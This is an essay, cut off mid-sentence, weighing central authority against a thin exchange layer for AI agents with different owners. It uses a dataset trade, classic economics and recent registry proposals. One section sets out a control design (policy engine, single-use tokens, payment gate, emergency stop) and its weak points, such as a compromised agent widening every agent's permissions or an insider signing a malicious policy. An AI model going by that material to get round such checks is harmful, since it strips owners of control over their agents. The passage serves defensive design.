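# Do Autonomous AI Agents Need a Central Authority, or Only a Thin Exchange Layer?

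## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a system that plans and acts over many steps towards a goal, usually for a person or organisation called its principal. Agents with different principals increasingly trade with one another, pass tasks along and work on joint projects. A firm that owns every agent in a system can settle any conflict among them by rewriting their instructions. Nobody can do that when the agents have different owners, so either something else has to settle their conflicts or the agents have to manage without an arbiter. One candidate is a central authority, a body that can bind the agents without their consent to each decision. Another is an exchange layer, a set of shared rules and services for identity, messages, transfers and records, with no power to give orders.

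A small trade raises most of the difficulties. Agent A wants to buy a dataset from agent B, and agent C checks the data. Each agent belongs to a different firm. The data is worth 100 to A's firm, keeping it is worth 50 to B's firm, and the price is 70. If all three agents do as agreed, A's firm gains 30 and B's gains 20, ignoring C's fee. Any price between 50 and 100 would benefit both firms.

One side usually has to go first, which gives the other a chance to cheat. If A pays and B sends nothing, B keeps both the money and the data, gaining 70 instead of 20, while A loses 70. If B sends the file and A never pays, A gains 100 instead of 30 and B loses 50. C could also cheat by skipping the tests and reporting that all is well.

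### Four jobs and two meanings of "centralised"

An authority over these three agents might do any of four jobs. It might assign work, such as telling C to test the file before noon, or make rules, such as making payment due a day after delivery. It might judge disputes, such as A's complaint that a fifth of the records are duplicates. It might also punish breaches, by taking money from B or shutting B out of later trades if it finds against B.

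An orchestrator, which is a central agent or program that divides a task, assigns the parts and checks the results, does the first job. Its checking differs from judging a dispute because it acts for whoever runs it, like a customer inspecting a delivery, and needs no power over a supplier who disagrees. A state does the other three jobs. It passes laws on sales, its courts hear disputes, and its bailiffs collect what is owed, but it mostly leaves buyers and sellers to decide who works for whom.

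"Centralised" can mean that one party directs the work, or that one party can bind the rest. A lead agent may direct a team whose members come from several owners, but it can't bind them if they can quit at any time. A single commercial court can bind the traders in a market without directing their work. Debates often confuse the two senses, but evidence about one does not apply to the other. If a team finishes sooner with a leader, that is no reason to give anyone the power to fine its members. Likewise, an argument against a world regulator of agents is not an argument against a lead agent on a coding project.

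The word "institution" is similarly ambiguous. Noriega (2007), in *Regulating Virtual Interactions*, a paper on rule-governed online systems, points out that economists use it for a set of conventions that constrain behaviour, while in ordinary speech people also use it for the organisation that guarantees those conventions. The case for a thin layer depends on how far conventions can work without an organisation to guarantee them.

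### What an exchange layer contains

The exchange layer has four parts. Identity lets A confirm that the agent offering the data is the same B it dealt with last month. A common message format lets A recognise an offer. A transfer service sends the 70 to B and the file to A. Records let either side show later what it sent and when.

Nothing in that list can make B deliver, decide whether the data is good, or charge anyone for a breach. If B takes the money and disappears, the record will show it, but someone else will have to act on the record.

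A and B can fill part of the gap by bringing in a trusted third party, someone outside the deal whom both rely on to hold items, judge the exchange or complete it. C would become one if it held the money and the file until its tests were done. It would have power over this trade only, and only because both sides had agreed to it. Game theorists also study the mediator, a weaker kind of trusted party that collects private information and recommends actions but cannot compel them. As a mediator, C might ask each side in confidence what the data is worth, then suggest a price of 70, which either could ignore.

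### What the parties owe, and what they may do

An obligation is something an agent or its principal must do, with a consequence if it fails. Once A has paid, B has an obligation to deliver. A sanction is a penalty that someone imposes for a breach. In the example, cheating earns B an extra 50, so only a sanction above 50 makes cheating unprofitable. If B expects to escape the sanction half the time, it must be above 100. For A, which would save the whole price of 70 by not paying, the thresholds are 70 and 140. An exit cost is what a party loses by leaving a deal before it is complete. Between payment and delivery, A's exit cost is 70 and B's is zero.

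*Agent Communication*, a textbook chapter by Chopra and Singh (2011), gives the standard formal treatment of promises between agents. It defines a commitment by its debtor, creditor, condition and result, in that order. B's promise would be (B, A, A pays 70, B delivers the dataset). When A pays, the commitment becomes unconditional, and B discharges it by delivering. So far nothing happens to B if it does not deliver, and the scheme even includes a "cancel" operation that the debtor performs alone.

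What Chopra and Singh call the context of a commitment sets the rules, often arbitrates disputes and penalises those who break their word. Their example is the auction site eBay, which may suspend a bidder who wins and does not pay. Here a company does the three jobs described earlier as the state's. The formalism needs someone in that role for a commitment to be an obligation in the full sense, but does not specify who.

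An agent's capability is what it is able to do. Delegated authority is permission that a principal passes to an agent, or one agent to another, within stated limits. Suppose A can spend anything in its owner's account, but the owner has approved purchases only up to 80. The price of 70 is within A's authority, but a price of 90 would not be, even though A has the money and the data would still be worth more than it cost. Similarly, if A gives C permission to read the file for testing, C becomes able to sell a copy but has no authority to do so.

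### From the contract net to language models

Researchers encountered the first of the four jobs long before the other three. *The Contract Net* (Smith, 1977) proposed a way for networked computers to share work by something like tendering, and *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) described it in full. A computer with a task to hand out acts as manager and announces the task, with a short description, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should contain and a deadline. Idle computers rank the announcements they have received and bid on the one that suits them best. The manager compares the bids and awards the contract.

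Smith tried this in a simulated network that mapped vehicle traffic. Computers without sensors acted as managers and announced the job of collecting signals. Sensor nodes bid to the nearest manager, and each manager picked a set of bidders that covered its area with a good mix of instruments. Managers and sensor nodes therefore used different criteria to choose each other.

Smith called the system decentralised because it had neither global control nor a global store of data. Any node could act as a manager, and a contractor could become one by splitting its own task. If a contractor failed, its manager could detect the failure and announce the task again. The system therefore had orchestration but no permanent orchestrator. Smith reported good performance in simulation, though he described many of his design choices as tentative.

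The contract net has almost no provision for judging and punishing. Bids were binding, but Smith specified no penalty for a node that did not deliver, and he dropped the central registration of contracts that an earlier system had used, partly to save messages. Smith could leave these out because a sensor node had no owner who would profit if it took the job and sent back noise. *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving* (Davis and Smith, 1981) defines the whole field as the *cooperative* solution of problems.

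The languages researchers then designed for agents kept much of this trust. In KQML, an early language from a US defence research programme, an agent that received a "tell" message was supposed to add the message's content to its own beliefs. If B told A that the dataset was clean, A would simply believe it. Chopra and Singh object that this works only if the same designers build all the agents and the agents cooperate. A later language, from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards association in Geneva, defined messages by the sender's beliefs and intentions, which no outsider can check. Chopra and Singh remark that when a shipment promised for Wednesday fails to arrive, the merchant's sincere belief that it would arrive hardly helps the customer.

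The same association standardised a version of the contract net. Under its rules (FIPA, 2002), a participant whose proposal wins is committed to doing the task. If it does not do the task, it sends a message reporting failure, and the procedure ends. FIPA's own members were free to ignore its standards. The protocol is a very good example of the message part of an exchange layer with no authority attached.

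Other researchers went the opposite way and proposed "electronic institutions", software counterparts of human ones, for open systems. *Communicating Open Systems*, by d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, describes these as systems whose agents come from different developers, represent different parties and pursue their own goals, as A, B and C do. The favourite model for an electronic institution was a Spanish fish auction. In the one Noriega describes, at Blanes in Catalonia, the auctioneer calls out falling prices until a buyer says "mine". The auction house checks beforehand that the buyer has enough credit, takes the money before the fish leaves the building, and pays the fisherman.

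In the software version, each agent trades through a program called a governor, which the institution controls. The governor passes on only the messages that the rules allow at that moment, so an agent cannot break a convention. *A Hybrid Architecture for Multi-Party Conversational Systems* (de Bayser, Cavalin and colleagues, 2017) traces the idea of such "laws" for software to work by Minsky in 1987. It also describes a later system that intercepts every message, blocks the unlawful ones and applies whatever consequence the law specifies.

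This does much more than an exchange layer. Noriega's list of an institution's concerns includes managing identity, which any layer does, but also setting the conventions, keeping them stable, enforcing commitments and allocating blame. However, the designers fix the rules beforehand and nobody can change them during a run, and Noriega concedes that public procurement or medical care would need more discretion. A governor also checks only the messages that pass through it. It can stop B from bidding out of turn, but a correctly formatted message can still carry a worthless file. At Blanes the auction house deals with this by weighing and labelling the boxes itself, and in the data trade C does that work. In *Institutional Reality and Norms*, Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira instead let agents decide for themselves whether to comply, and the institution monitors what they do.

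Little of this reached wide use. In *Fetch.ai*, Wooldridge, Bagoly and colleagues (2025) blame weak computers, poor language interfaces, the difficulty of telling an agent what one wants and, perhaps most important, academic tools that did not fit the way programmers work. Their example of the difficulty with preferences is travel booking, where a human assistant knows without asking that nobody flying from London to Delhi wants a nine-hour stopover in Moscow to save £10. Three of the five authors work for the company whose agent platform the paper recommends, so the complaint about other people's tools deserves some caution. The point about preferences is easier to accept, and it explains the revival, because language models can take a loosely worded request and fill in much of what the user left unsaid, and agents that run on them can act on the web and make purchases.

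The question of authority has reopened because strangers' agents can now do useful business with each other, so it is no longer safe to assume the common purpose that let Smith leave out judges and penalties. Cleverness alone would not have reopened it, because a cleverer agent is not necessarily more autonomous. Chopra and Singh count an agent as autonomous if no other agent directly controls its actions, and by that test a crude bidding program with a price cap is as autonomous as one that reads its owner's messages to work out what to buy. Goujon (2026) records in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* that industry has meanwhile returned to shared protocols, including Agent2Agent, which the Linux Foundation now governs.

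### Three positions

Supporters of a central authority believe that agents with different owners need a body above them that can make rules, settle disputes, punish breaches and perhaps direct the work. Supporters of a thin exchange layer believe that agents need to share only identity, messages, transfer and records, and that the parties can arrange the rest. Supporters of a federation want a union whose members still govern themselves but give limited, listed powers to common bodies.

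They part on six questions, which the data trade puts in concrete form:

1. Can A and B swap the money for the file safely without a trusted third party?
2. If B breaks its promise, can anything short of a central authority make it pay?
3. Does the same layer serve both sides when A is far more capable than B, or its owner far richer?
4. Would a hundred agents like these finish a large job without a leader?
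5. Who looks after the people whose details are in the dataset and who never agreed to the sale?
6. Does whoever runs the exchange layer end up as an authority anyway?

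## The case for a central authority

Four arguments support putting an authority above agents with different owners. Each addresses a different problem and would justify a different kind of authority.

### Promises and the power to compel

The oldest argument comes from the English philosopher Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651). He wrote about people, but his problem is the one A and B face over the dataset: somebody has to perform first. Most of the reasoning is in the chapter *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, and it goes like this:

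1. People with no common power over them are in a state of war. Hobbes does not mean constant fighting. He compares war to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days and not a single shower. What people lack is any assurance of peace.
2. In a covenant, at least one side performs later and the other has to trust it in the meantime. Buying with ready money is different, because goods and payment change hands together.
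3. Promises alone do not hold people, since "the bonds of words are too weak to bridle mens ambition". Pride in keeping one's word would help, but Hobbes thinks it too rare to count on, especially among people who pursue wealth.
4. Whoever performs first therefore has no assurance that the other will follow. Any reasonable suspicion makes the covenant void.
5. A common power with the right and the force to compel performance removes the fear, so the covenant stands and the first party must perform.
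6. People who grant someone the right to govern also grant the means, including money for soldiers and the appointment of magistrates.

Hobbes thought people ought to keep their word, and in the next chapter, *Of Other Lawes of Nature*, he makes it a law of nature that they perform their covenants. But he claims that knowing this is not enough to make them do it.

In the data trade, if A pays first, it gains 30 when B delivers and loses 70 when B does not, so it should pay first only if it thinks B is more than 70% likely to deliver. If B goes first, it needs to be about 71% sure that A will pay. Two honest agents that are each 60% sure of the other will therefore never trade, and their firms lose a joint gain of 50. A sanction above 50 that B could not escape would make A nearly certain of delivery, so the authority could be worth having even if it never punished anyone.

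Developers might try to reproduce the pride that Hobbes considered rare by training agents to keep promises. But A usually has no way to inspect B's training, and an owner who profits from cheating can deploy a different agent, so some consequence still has to reach the owner.

This argument supports giving an authority two of the four jobs, punishing breaches and judging disputes. It supports judging because, without a common power, each party decides for itself whether its fears are justified. It gives little reason for an authority to write the rules, since A and B choose their own terms, and no reason for it to tell C when to test the file. The argument also applies only when one side performs before the other.

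An authority strong enough to compel A and B can also cheat them, and this is the most serious objection to Hobbes. The economist Daron Acemoglu used it to criticize the "political Coase theorem", the idea that if bargaining costs nothing, people will agree on efficient policies however power is divided between them. He argued that no one outside can hold a sovereign to its promises. Suppose the body that judges data trades has a rule that earns it 10 and costs the traders 40. They could pay it 20 to drop the rule, and everyone would be better off. But the body could take the money and then bring the rule back, and no higher court could stop it. The traders foresee this and don't pay, so the bad rule stays. They are in the position of Hobbes's first performer, and the sovereign is the party they cannot trust.

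One reply is to let the authority limit its own power in binding ways. *The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory experiment in which players reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even where using them meant shifting political power from one player to another. Another reply is that an authority over agents need not be sovereign. If a company judges disputes in a marketplace, courts can hold it to its contracts, though this works much less well across borders than it does within one country. This second reply also implies that Hobbes's argument is most convincing for a body with far less power than the sovereign he had in mind.

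### Problems that contracts cannot reach

Enforcing promises doesn't constrain people who never made any. Bostrom (2005) bases a much larger claim on this kind of problem in *What is a Singleton?*, which defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine. Bostrom thinks a good singleton could solve coordination problems that may be unsolvable while many independent powers remain at the top, such as arms races and a race to colonise space that would burn up shared resources.

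The same structure can appear in an ordinary market. Suppose ten firms have agents that compete to buy the same datasets. Any firm can spend 10 on a faster agent and win business worth 15, taken equally from the other nine. A firm gains 5 by doing this whatever the others do, so all ten do it. Each then wins as much business as it loses and is out the 10 it spent. If only two firms agreed to stop, each would lose about 13 to the other eight, which is more than the 10 it was losing before. If all ten signed a pact to stop, each would break even, but a firm that refused to sign when the others did would gain 5 at their expense. Hobbes's judge can enforce the pact only against firms that signed it, so stopping the tenth firm requires a rule that binds it without its consent.

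This argument supports an authority that makes rules for everyone and punishes those who break them, but not one that manages anybody's work. Bostrom says a singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, acting as a "subtle enforcer" of a few background conditions while a great variety of independent agents pursue their own goals inside it.

Bostrom also extends the concept of a singleton beyond central bodies, which weakens it as an argument for one. A moral code could be a singleton if everyone followed it and it were self-enforcing, for example because its followers gave each other preferential treatment. In the bidding case, sellers might refuse to deal with firms that joined the speed race. Bostrom says such a code depends on whether people can monitor and enforce compliance, so the sellers would have to be able to tell which agents were too fast. If they can, the problem still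 requires coordination but may not require a regulator.

The wrong people could gain control of the authority. Holcombe, an economist who also applies Coase's reasoning to politics, defines the elite as those who can easily bargain over public policy. They can therefore get policies that benefit themselves and often harm others. A rule-maker for agents would be very exposed to this, because half a dozen large AI developers can coordinate far more easily than a million small firms that own agents.

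Bostrom raises the danger himself: "All the eggs are in one basket." When a state goes bad, its people can leave, other states can overtake it or intervene, and better-run neighbours provide a model for reform. None of this would work against a bad singleton, and good enough surveillance might make it permanently stable. He replies that a good singleton could deliberately keep a variety of societies inside itself. That seems to offer no safeguard if the singleton is captured, because it would then have no reason to keep the variety.

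A better reply is to limit the authority to the scope of the problem. The ten bidders need a rule for their market, and if its regulator goes wrong, they can move to other markets. Bostrom's argument supports a world authority only where a single holdout anywhere can spoil the outcome for everyone, which may be true of dangerous weapons but isn't true of dataset sales.

### Seeing, stopping and answering for agents

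Firms that run many agents have a more immediate reason to want an authority. Charlotte Dunlap of the research firm GlobalData, quoted by the technology trade site Verdict, says companies are struggling to manage hundreds or thousands of agents that different teams have built on different platforms. She says most organisations cannot see which agents they have, what the agents are for or what they may do.

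Software companies now sell "control planes" as the remedy. A control plane sits above the agents, monitors them and enforces policy on all of them, whoever built them. Verdict contrasts this with an orchestration framework, which only coordinates agents. ServiceNow sells an AI Control Tower that it says covers every agent, model and action in a business, and Salesforce has a rival built on its MuleSoft software. IBM presents the next version of watsonx Orchestrate as a control plane, so product names don't reliably distinguish the two categories. Microsoft and Oracle instead keep governance inside their own platforms. These descriptions come from the vendors, and Verdict has no figures on how well any of the products work.

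Goujon, who works for IBM France, sets out a much more detailed design, the AAM/5C model (Autonomic Architecture Model / 5 Capabilities). He argues that a system of agents needs two levels of control. Agents must negotiate with their peers, because actions that are harmless on their own can conflict. But peers can agree on something the firm forbids, or an attacker may have taken over one of them, so he treats an agreement between agents as "only a proposal" and argues that a separate authority must decide what happens.

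Suppose A's firm used this design with a spending limit of 80, and A and B agreed on a price of 90:

1. A submits the purchase as a proposal. It has no means of paying by itself.
2. A policy engine, which always gives the same verdict on the same inputs, compares the proposal with a signed policy that two people have approved. It refuses, and A has to plan again.
3. If A comes back with a price of 70, the engine approves it and signs a proof of its decision. A different component then issues a single-use token that expires in less than a second and names a responsible human.
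4. A gate in front of the payment system checks the token against the payment, writes the payment to a log and lets it through. Without a valid token, the gate blocks the payment.

The log lets people see what the agents did, and the name on the token identifies someone who can answer for it. An emergency stop works independently of the whole chain.

This supports an authority that makes rules and judges actions before agents take them. The system can also punish an agent by quarantining it and canceling its tokens, but its main aim is to prevent violations. Goujon does not want the authority to assign work, which his agents divide among themselves. The arguments from Hobbes and Bostrom do not require a central authority to assign tasks either, so the case for one that does has to rest on measured performance.

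Putting every act through one checkpoint creates a single point of failure. If the policy engine goes down, every agent stops, and an attacker who controls it controls what all of them may do. To deal with breakdowns, Goujon proposes duplicating the identity and token services. For low- and medium-risk acts, he would also issue permissions in advance, which the gate can check without calling the engine. High-risk acts would wait, because he would rather block them than allow them under a permission that nobody can reliably revoke.

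To guard against takeover, he divides five signing keys among different holders, so that whoever authorises an act cannot also erase the record of it. He concedes that an attacker who compromised the agent running the policy engine could expand every agent's permissions, and that none of his main technical defences is strong against an insider who helps to sign a malicious policy.

Agents without an authority have a weak point too. If they decide by voting, a group of *n* can tolerate *f* compromised members only if *n* is at least 3*f* + 1, a standard result in computer science. A group of five can therefore tolerate one compromised member, and a group of three cannot tolerate any. A separate authority has a real advantage here because, in Goujon's design, compromised agents beyond that number can wreck the group's coordination, but their votes alone still cannot authorise a payment.

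There is little evidence for the design as a whole. Goujon's book is a preprint without peer review, its performance figures are targets, and his employer sells a product of this general kind. The design also covers only one organisation's systems. A's firm can stop A from overpaying because it owns A, but it cannot make B deliver. If the two firms wanted a common policy engine, they would first have to agree on who signs the policy. The oversight argument is a good argument for giving every owner authority over its own agents, but it does not extend to agents that belong to someone else.

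### Giving the courts someone to summon

The usual recourse for a broken contract is to sue, which requires a defendant. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that the law currently has no dependable way to find one when an agent breaks the contract. Agents have no equivalent of a person's registered name and address, or of a company's entry in a public register. The company's entry says where to deliver legal papers, so a creditor need not track down its shareholders.

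As an example of what agents may soon do, she cites a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, in which an agent must turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. An agent that passed would sign supply contracts, arrange insurance and perhaps hire people. If it failed to pay a supplier, the supplier might never find out who had launched it.

Hadfield proposes a public register that ties each agent to a person or company that is accountable for it. Legislatures might eventually let agents sue and be sued in their own right, in which case the agents would need assets or insurance to pay claims. She would also require anyone who deals with an agent to check its registration. The state could then cut off an agent by revoking its registration, because the agent could still send offers but no one could lawfully accept them. Private registers could handle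 dealings among their members, but Hadfield thinks outsiders need a public one.

Her argument therefore supports judging and punishing, mostly by existing courts, and a rule that agents must register before they trade. It is the most modest of the four arguments and probably the most persuasive for agents with different owners, because the owners cannot easily provide these functions themselves.

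Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a newer and still more modest scheme, which came out of an August 2026 workshop with 25 people from AI companies, universities, standards bodies and regulators. Each agent would register with a third party and receive a pseudonymous identifier that works like a number plate. Nobody could identify the owner from it alone, but someone the agent has harmed could ask the registry to trace it. The identifiers are pseudonymous partly to protect privacy, since central registries could expose a great deal about agents and the people behind them. The scheme needs no new law or government body, and checking an identifier is optional.

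The lighter scheme, however, lacks an important off-switch. Revoking an agent's registration stops the agent only if other parties have to check that it is registered. Where checking is optional, a dishonest owner can leave its agent unregistered and look for customers who don't check.

Both versions also have trouble with copies. Hadfield and colleagues note that people can clone an agent, split it into different versions or merge it with another. If B's owner runs a thousand copies and one of them cheats, a court can still use the register to find the owner. But some lawyers want the law to influence agents directly, by making it harder for a misbehaving agent to reach its goals. The owner's name is not enough for that. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of punishing Claude to deter Qwen, a model from a different company. The penalty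 would fall on the wrong agent, and the one that did the damage would have no reason to change.

With registration, the state knows who is responsible for an agent, but not what to require of them. Friedrich Hayek objected to central planning because the relevant knowledge is dispersed among many people, and governments face a different version of that problem with AI. Hadfield herself points out that a few private companies hold most of the knowledge about what AI models can do, and that even they have no science that predicts how a new model will behave. A government that wrote detailed technical rules for agents would largely be guessing.

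Her reply is a "regulatory market", an idea she developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. The government would set only the outcome, for example that registered selling agents must deliver more than 99.9% of paid orders. Private regulators would compete to design the tests and technical requirements that achieve it, and each AI company would have to choose a regulator. Companies would be tempted to choose the most lenient one, so the government would license the regulators and make them keep showing that their methods meet the target.

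This greatly reduces what officials need to know. They can leave the design of the tests to specialists, but they still need a way to check whether the failure rate is below one in a thousand. That may be most of the difficulty for harms that are rarer or harder to count than a missing file.

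## The case for a thin exchange layer

Supporters of a thin exchange layer would go further than a regulatory market and leave most decisions to the people and agents who already know the relevant facts.

### What a planner cannot know

The reasoning comes from Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek accepts that a panel of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but argues that it would lack knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. These facts change constantly, and statistics cannot convey them to a central office because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location or quality. Hayek therefore wants the "man on the spot" to decide.

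That man also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and he can learn most of it from prices. If a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises and people who use tin start to economise, without needing to know which happened. The makers of substitutes see more demand and adjust as well, and so do their suppliers.

The data trade works the same way. Only A's firm knows that the data is worth 100 to it, and only B's firm knows that keeping it is worth 50. To decide whether the sale should go ahead, an authority would have to ask both firms, and both would have reason to exaggerate. The agents only have to find a price they can both accept. If another buyer offers B 120 for exclusive rights, B will want more than 100 and A will look for different data, without learning who the other buyer is.

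Modern AI weakens this argument somewhat, because a central planner could now read far more facts than any office could in 1945. But reading more would not stop firms from exaggerating, and people often work out what something is worth to them only when they have to choose.

Hayek argues against the planner who assigns work and resources. He gives no reason to abolish judges or penalties, and he later praises the law because it lets people know which facts they can count on when planning.

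### Programs that own and trade

Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*, quote that passage and apply Hayek's ideas to software. They had in mind large networks of programs with different owners and different goals. They called their approach "agoric", after the Greek word for a marketplace, and it needs only a few basic rules:

- No program can read or alter the inside of another. Programmers call this encapsulation, and Miller and Drexler compare it to property rights.
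- A program can contact another only if it had access from the start, if a program with access passes it on, or if it created the other program itself.
- Programs can own computing resources, such as memory and processor time, and sell them to each other.

Prices can then guide the use of computer resources as they guide the use of tin. Suppose a program gets five requests an hour for the same answer, and each calculation costs 0.5. The program should store the answer as long as the memory costs less than 2.5 an hour. If other programs bid the rent up to 3, it should delete the answer and recalculate it for each request. No central scheduler needs information about what the answer is for. A companion paper by Drexler and Miller (1988), *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*, proposes an auction for processor time.

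The programs don't need to be clever. Miller and Drexler cite laboratory markets in which people who could only make and accept bids soon reached the prices that are optimal under economic theory. Spencer Star ran similar markets with simple programs and got comparable results.

The most attractive feature of this design is that some of its rules are impossible to break. If the underlying system is secure, a program that has not been given access to another program cannot enter it, so no authority needs to police that boundary. A legal system, by contrast, can only punish a burglar after the break-in.

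But encapsulation does not stop B from taking the money and sending a worthless file. Miller and Drexler's remedy is reputation. They prefer seeking out sellers with good records to blacklisting bad ones, because a blacklisted seller can come back under a new name. A newcomer with no record could put down a bond. Cheating earns B an extra 50, so B would not profit from it if it meant losing a bond of 60. But both sides would have to trust someone to hold the bond and judge the work. Miller and Drexler also knew of no secure way to move money between machines that distrust each other without trusted third parties acting as banks. Blockchain designers have since tried to overcome this limitation.

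### Promises instead of orders

Mark Burgess, a computer scientist, proposed promise theory in 2004 to explain the workings of CFEngine, a program he had designed to manage computers in data centres. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) applies the theory to the new generation of AI agents. The theory's basic rule is "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself."

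Cooperation requires two promises, one to give and one to accept. If B promises A up to 1,000 records a day and A promises to accept 600, at most 600 can pass between them each day. Burgess calls an instruction without such agreement an imposition, and compares it to throwing a ball to someone who isn't expecting it. An agent can still have a leader, but only if it has promised to follow one.

In *A static Theory of Promises*, Bergstra and Burgess (2008) explain why they prefer promises to obligations. They define a promise as an intention that an agent appears to have and has made known to others, whether or not it is sincere. They accept that a promise can create an obligation but deny that it is nothing more than that obligation, and they call this position "non-obligationism". Promises are useful because they change what others expect, and when an agent breaks one, others trust its next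 one less.

This is good advice for designers. Writing "B must deliver" in a specification does not make B deliver, and Burgess points out that even soldiers can refuse orders. A designer who asks what B has actually promised, and how far to trust that promise, is more likely to notice that A needs a second supplier.

CFEngine shows that software built this way can work on a very large scale. But the computers in a data centre usually serve one operator, who has no reason to let one machine cheat another, so CFEngine is much weaker evidence about agents that gain from each other's losses.

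With such agents, promise theory runs into Hobbes's problem. Burgess treats a contract as a loop of conditional promises, in which B will deliver if A pays and A will pay if B delivers. Each is waiting for the other, so he concludes that one agent must take the risk of acting unconditionally. If A goes first and B disappears, Burgess says A "only has its own policy to blame", since it could have planned for the failure or lined up other suppliers. That is reasonable if B's server broke down, but it is a strange way to assign the loss if B never intended to deliver.

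He is also sceptical of sanctions, because agents that break rules are often unable or unwilling to comply. Sanctions are useless against an agent that is unable to comply, but an unwilling one may change its mind if it would lose more than it gains by breaking the rule. Promise theory can accommodate such penalties, since B could promise in advance to give up a deposit if it fails to deliver. The theory cannot so easily justify a penalty for someone who never agreed to it, such as the tenth firm that refuses to join a pact against faster agents.

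Relying on promises can also take a lot of effort. Burgess finds that when a delivery passes through a chain of intermediaries, the number of promises needed to give everyone full assurance grows with the square of the number of intermediaries, so a chain twice as long needs about four times as many promises. In practice, people often just trust the others because keeping track of so many promises is too much work.

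### Bargaining instead of regulation

Miller and Drexler did not expect programs to trade over everything. They relied on the economist Ronald Coase's explanation of why firms exist. Every market deal has costs, such as advertising and negotiation, and a firm avoids many of them by giving its staff instructions. Coase later used the same idea to analyse pollution and other harms to third parties. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* starts from his work on harms and makes the most ambitious case for letting agents settle matters among themselves. Krier, who wrote the essay in a personal capacity, leads a policy team at Google DeepMind.

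According to the Coase theorem, if bargaining costs nothing and everyone knows who has which rights, people will reach the outcome with the highest total value. In the simplest version, that outcome is the same no matter who has the rights to begin with.

Krier's example is a delivery truck that could take a street where a child has asthma. Suppose the fumes would cost the family 6 and a detour would cost the truck's owner 4. If the family has a right to clean air, the owner would have to pay them at least 6 to use the street, so the truck takes the detour. If the owner has a right to use the street, the family can pay the owner 5 to keep the truck away, which leaves both sides better off by 1. Either way the truck takes the detour, and the right affects only who pays. If the detour cost 9, the truck would use the street in both cases.

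Now suppose finding the other side and making a deal costs 3. A deal over the detour is worth only 2, so if the truck has the right to use the street, it drives through and the child breathes the fumes. Krier argues that costs like these are the main reason societies rely on regulation. A ban on diesel trucks would protect this child, but it would also stop trips that are worth far more than the harm they do.

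He expects AI agents to make such deals almost free. Everyone would have a personal agent that knew its owner's preferences in detail, for example that loud music is fine on Saturday but not on Sunday. It would reduce three kinds of cost:

1. **Finding the other side.** The family's agent broadcasts a high price for driving a diesel truck down the street.
2. **Negotiating.** The truck's agent instantly compares that price with the cost of the detour. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, other people's agents can drop their prices to zero or even below.
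3. **Enforcing the deal.** An automated escrow holds the money until the conditions are met, and a reputation system warns others about agents that don't pay.

The plan is a vision, not a description of a working market. Making bargaining effortless also has a drawback, which a reader pointed out in a comment under Krier's essay. Effort can show that a person is serious. AI has made it easy to send hundreds of tailored job applications, and employers now find it harder to tell who wants the job. If making an offer takes no effort, B might get a million offers for its dataset and not know which ones to take seriously.

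### Holdouts and starting rights

A deal that needs everyone's consent gives each person the power to block it. Suppose a developer would pay up to 80 to put up an ugly building, and ten neighbours would each accept 5 in compensation. A total of 50 would satisfy them all. But if nine of them ask for 5 and the last demands 40, the total is 85, which is more than the developer will pay, so the project doesn't go ahead.

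Krier proposes a voluntary bargaining club. Each owner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software uses the numbers to make one take-it-or-leave-it offer that pays every owner the same amount. He says owners then have no reason to inflate their numbers, because doing so could prevent the deal but would not increase their payment.

That is true only of owners whose numbers don't set the price. If everyone has to agree and everyone gets the same amount, the payment cannot be lower than the highest number any owner enters. An owner who expects the developer to pay up to 8 each could enter 7 instead of 5, and all ten would get 7. The risk that the deal will fail discourages this but doesn't remove the temptation.

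Krier suggests that people who keep making absurd demands should be taxed on the value they claim. Someone who says a house is worth $10 million in order to block a project would have to pay tax on $10 million. Krier would also make any group that vetoes a project compensate the wider public for what it loses, such as cheaper housing. These measures would probably work better than the club, but they are no longer voluntary. A neighbour who wants to block the building has no reason to join a scheme that taxes him for it, so someone has to be able to impose the tax.

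The parties also need to know who has which rights before they can bargain, such as whether residents have a right to quiet or their neighbours have a right to make noise. Krier says that agents cannot settle this, because it is a collective choice about values. He would start from the rights that courts have developed over centuries and let democratic politics change them, with agents helping citizens deliberate.

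He also admits that the starting rights can affect more than who pays. A poor farmer may sell the right to pollute his land cheaply because he needs cash now, and people often demand far more to give up a right than they would pay to get it. He would therefore replace bargaining with votes that count equally for some community decisions.

### Where the state comes back in

Krier thinks that agents would still need a state. If the truck's agent agrees to pay a fee and its company then refuses, he says, a court must be able to enforce the deal. He also accepts that nobody can bargain with someone who wants to release a deadly pathogen, so the state must forbid catastrophic acts outright. He calls the state in this role a "framework guarantor", as opposed to a central planner.

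His thin layer therefore depends on an authority. The state would still define property, judge disputes, punish breaches and set limits on what agents may do. It would make far fewer detailed rules, such as which trucks may use which streets at what times. In practice, he and someone like Hadfield disagree much less than the slogans suggest, and mostly about how many rules the authority should write.

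Courts would also be of little use for most of the deals Krier has in mind, because nobody sues over a fee of a few cents. He accepts that enforcement may sometimes cost more than the contract is worth and relies on escrow and reputation in those cases. Cheap agents could easily increase the number of small contracts much faster than court costs fall, and most of those contracts would then depend on whoever runs the escrow.

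### What today's protocols do

Developers have already built much of an exchange layer. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A) in 2025 for messages between agents, and later that year the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registries of agents on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain. Together they could handle the data trade like this:

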